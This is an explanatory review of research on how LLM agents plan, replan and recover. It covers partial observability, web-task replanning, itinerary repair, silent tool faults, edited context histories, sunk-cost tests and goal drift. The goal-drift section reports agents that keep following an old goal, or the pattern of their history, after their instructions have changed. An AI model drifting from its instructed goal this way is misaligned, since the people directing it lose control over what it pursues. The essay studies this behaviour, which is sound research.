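An agent also has to decide how far ahead to plan when it can't see the whole world. Huang, Cao and colleagues compare two approaches in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026). An aggressive agent fills the gaps in its knowledge with assumptions, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when an action fails. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, for example to the door of an unexplored room, and plans again after looking inside.

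The experiments tested Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 problems, each with nine rooms and a coin. The agent knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. Some aggressive agents also received statistics about the connections, for example that room 3 was west of room 8 in 83% of cases.

Aggressive and conservative agents solved similar shares of the problems. With the statistics, the aggressive agents called the model about 40% less often. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and failed far more often along the way.

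A plan that depends on several assumptions often fails even when each one is likely to be true. If a route needs five connections, and each independently has an 83% chance of existing, the whole route exists with probability 0.83⁵, or about 39%.

Whether this matters depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose a conservative agent makes ten model calls and one failed attempt, while an aggressive agent makes six calls and three failed attempts. The aggressive agent saves four calls but fails two more times, so it does better only if one failure is less bad than two extra calls. That may be true when a failure is a wrong click on a website, but not when it is a ruined laboratory sample.

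Huang and colleagues did not give the statistics to the conservative agents, which could have used them only to choose which door to try first. The 40% therefore combines the benefit of having the information with the benefit of planning further ahead.

Some of the agents wrote their assumptions in PDDL, a formal planning language in the tradition of STRIPS, and a separate planning program then found the route. These agents had to enter a connection that was 83% likely as a plain fact. The aggressive agents that used PDDL treated the statistics as almost certain. A traveller who did the same would write "the bridge is open" when p was 0.9, and her plan would ignore the 0.1 chance that it was closed. The statistics were exact for this set of problems. Huang and colleagues expect wrong statistics to cause failures, but they didn't test this.

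Other agents started out aggressive and became conservative after a set number of failures. When the model wrote the plan itself, this switch reduced failures with almost no increase in calls. With PDDL, the results were mixed, partly because DeepSeek-Flash often lost track of which room it was in.

### Second plans on live websites

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. The model wrote a list of subgoals, in ordinary language or in PDDL, and then tried to carry them out. If several attempts at a subgoal failed, the model could replan once, either from the last completed subgoal or from scratch.

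With gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, one round of replanning substantially raised the share of tasks completed, but the new plans looked less like human ones.

| | Ordinary language, before | Ordinary language, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with a direct match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps split into smaller ones | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
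| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

By the time it replans, the agent has explored the site, so its second plan may leave out steps it has found it can't carry out or has already completed. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of whether a revision is an improvement.

Better plans could solve only part of the problem. When gpt-5-nano received plans based on human annotations, it still completed only 36.4% of tasks, and about a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. Of two other inexpensive models, claude-haiku-4.5 completed 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 completed 17.3% and gained little from replanning. The researchers used gpt-5-nano to judge whether tasks, including its own, were complete, though they checked a sample by hand.

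### Revising a trip

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to revise an itinerary when a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable.

- In full replanning, a language model extracts the requirements from the traveller's request, and a constraint-solving program builds a new itinerary.
- In repair, a program without a language model replaces the affected part of the plan, and widens the repair if that doesn't work.
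- In local editing, a language model adds, removes or replaces individual items.

The benchmark has 500 cases with one disruption. In 125 of these, no valid trip remains, and the agent should report this. Another 200 cases have two or three disruptions at once, and all have a solution. The table shows each method with its most successful language model, and the average number of changes in successful revisions.

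| Method | One disruption: success | One disruption: changes | Several disruptions: success | Several disruptions: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 97.0% | 6.6 | 93.0% | 9.1 |
| Repair (no language model) | 96.8% | 1.0 | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| Local editing (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 88.6% | 1.0 | 75.5% | 2.2 |

No method was best on every measure. After one disruption, repair succeeded as often as full replanning and kept about 93% of the original arrangements, compared with 65% for full replanning. After several disruptions, full replanning succeeded slightly more often than repair but changed much more of the original plan.

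As in Tewari's threshold model, the choice then depends on what each change costs. Suppose a successful revision is worth 100 and a failed one nothing. For several disruptions, repair is better if each change costs more than about 0.62, because

0.93 × (100 − 9.07 × 0.62) ≈ 0.89 × (100 − 2.23 × 0.62)

Small changes to a plan can still take a lot of computation. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and a single disruption, local editing used an average of 19,486 tokens (words or pieces of words) per case, while full replanning used 938. Repair usually took about two seconds, but in 12 of the 200 harder cases it reached the five-minute time limit without finishing.

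Yuan and colleagues didn't ask the constraint solver to preserve the old itinerary, so a solver with a penalty for changes might change less of it. Each method also had its own limits on what it could try, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Each disruption removes something the itinerary uses, which always gives the agent a clear signal that the old plan has failed. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent would abandon an itinerary that still worked but was no longer the best.

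### Failures without an error message

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that helps separate failures to notice a change from failures to update beliefs or to plan. Agents complete tasks by calling other programs, known as tools, some of which fail. A tool may return an error message or a plausible-looking but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. The fault may last for one call or for the whole task.

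Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tasks. They ran each task once without faults and once with each kind of fault. An agent recovers if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another route after a permanent one, or stops when no route remains. The table shows the average recovery rate for agents whose instructions warned them that tools might fail.

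| | Fault lasts for one call | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error message | 81% | 38% |
| Tool returns a wrong result | 28% | 18% |

Agents that receive an error message notice the fault. They usually recover if they only need to try again, but not if they have to find another route or give up. So when a fault is permanent and visible, most failures happen after the agent has noticed it, although the agent may also wrongly believe that the fault is temporary. When a tool returns a wrong result without an error message, many agents accept it and carry on.

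Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed but only 6% when a tool returned one wrong result. With the warning, it completed 28% of tasks when a tool returned one wrong result. The model could evidently handle more of these faults than it did unprompted, but the warning also described how to recover, so noticing more faults may not explain the whole gain.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports a finding from other researchers that has the same ambiguity. When faulty results came with a message that named the problem and listed tools for recovering from it, success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Testing a message that named only the problem would show more clearly how much of the difficulty lies in noticing it.

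Larger models weren't much better at recovering from faults. Among the six models in ToolMaze with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks without faults, but only 5 points in recovery. These models came from several developers and differed in more than size. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which blocks tools in longer tasks, also finds that agents miss silent failures and explore too few alternatives.

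Scores on such tests can be misleading if the experimenter inserts faults at random. An agent may sensibly retry a tool and still score badly because the fault happens to continue (*Bench2Robust*, 2026). That benchmark therefore specifies in advance whether the agent should retry, switch to another tool or stop in each case.

### A corrected record of an uncorrected world

An agent's context contains its past mistakes, and designers often shorten or tidy it to save space or to help the agent recover. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the tidied context no longer matches the world. They froze agents partway through a task, edited the context or the world, and had gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 continue from there.

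In the first test, the agent was filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, and had entered a wrong value. The researchers used 319 such moments and measured how many of the next two or three unfinished entries the agent got right. The wrong entry was usually one of those measured.

| What the record showed | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original mistake | 50% |
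| The mistake, with an uninformative note | 51% |
| The mistake, with a note giving the correct value | 66% |
| The correct value, as if the agent had entered it | 44% |

The last record also contained the correct value, but it led to worse results than leaving the mistake alone. The agent may have assumed the entry was finished and not gone back to it, but that could explain only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost, because the other 4.1 came from other entries. Most runs also used all their permitted steps, so some agents might have corrected more if they had been allowed more steps.

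In the second test, the agent had just changed a database in a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers independently varied whether the record reported success and whether the database actually contained the change. The table shows the share of whole tasks that the agents completed.

| | Record reports failure | Record reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 45% | 28% |
| Change is present | 38% | 49% |

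Agents did better when the record was true. When the step had already added a row to the database, claude-sonnet-5 added the row again in 51% of runs if the record falsely reported failure, but in only 4% if it correctly reported success. An agent that trusts a false record is like the traveller who still believes that p is 0.9, because the error is in its belief rather than its plan.

The failure message also included a statement that no data had changed, which may explain part of the difference. Pakhomov and colleagues deliberately created the mismatches in the apps, but mismatches also arose on their own in the grid tasks. Of 1,074 runs that the agent declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the agent's record showed as successfully entered.

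### Money already spent

Agents might also stick to a failing plan because they have already invested in it, as people sometimes do. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a test that psychologists have used with people. The model played a finance executive who invests $10 million in one of two divisions, learns how that division performed, and then divides another $20 million between the two.

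When the first division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had chosen it. People in the original experiment instead invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

The model behaved differently in other settings. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they continued the failing investment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In another study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of the new money on average. This is weak evidence that the model honours sunk costs, because the executive's stock options depended on the division, so the character stood to gain from supporting it.

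*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) finds no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the model's willingness to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points in any condition, compared with about 35 points in people. But the stories stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so the model had little to work out. By contrast, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the question mentioned sunk costs.

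These tests mostly use short stories about an investment. But an agent on a long task has its own earlier actions in its context, and it may continue them for reasons unrelated to what it has already invested.

### Old holdings under a new goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of the problem, finds some drift in every agent it tests. It links the drift to pattern-matching, the tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. This tendency grows stronger as the context gets longer.

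Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models in a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent has an instrumental subgoal of minimising emissions until it passes a stated threshold, and then has to return to maximising profit. It must recognise for itself that it has passed the threshold.

In the hardest version, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, ran the fund for a 32-step emissions phase and ten more steps. A newer model then took over with the whole history in its context. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested each new budget in profitable shares, but they didn't sell the environmental shares they already held, even though their instructions explicitly covered the total budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently sold all of those shares within ten steps.

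Suppose the fund holds 100 in environmental shares and receives 20 of new money each quarter. If the agent invests only the new money in profitable shares, environmental shares still make up half the fund after five quarters and a third after ten. The agent could have moved the whole fund at once by selling the environmental shares and buying profitable ones.

Of these experiments, this one most resembles the example of the traveller who says the bridge is probably shut but stays in the queue. The agents took the subgoal's expiry into account when making new purchases, but not when managing what they already owned. Either sunk costs or copying the pattern in the history could produce this behaviour. Copying fits the finding that most of the newer models drifted little when they had run the fund themselves from the start, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had trouble.

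In a different version, the researchers replaced the goal in the instructions after 15 steps without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. They may not have noticed the new one, or they may have noticed it and followed the history instead. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new goal.

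The results may not carry over to stronger models, since most of the models in these experiments are older, smaller or cheaper than the best available in autumn 2026. GPT-4o-mini drifted when messages in the simulation pressed it to abandon its goal, while the newer models hardly drifted until Menon and colleagues gave them GPT-4o-mini's history. The test environments are also small and artificial, apart from the live websites, and the experimenters usually chose what would change and when. To find out why an agent keeps a plan, they would also have to ask it what it now believes and what it expects from each alternative.
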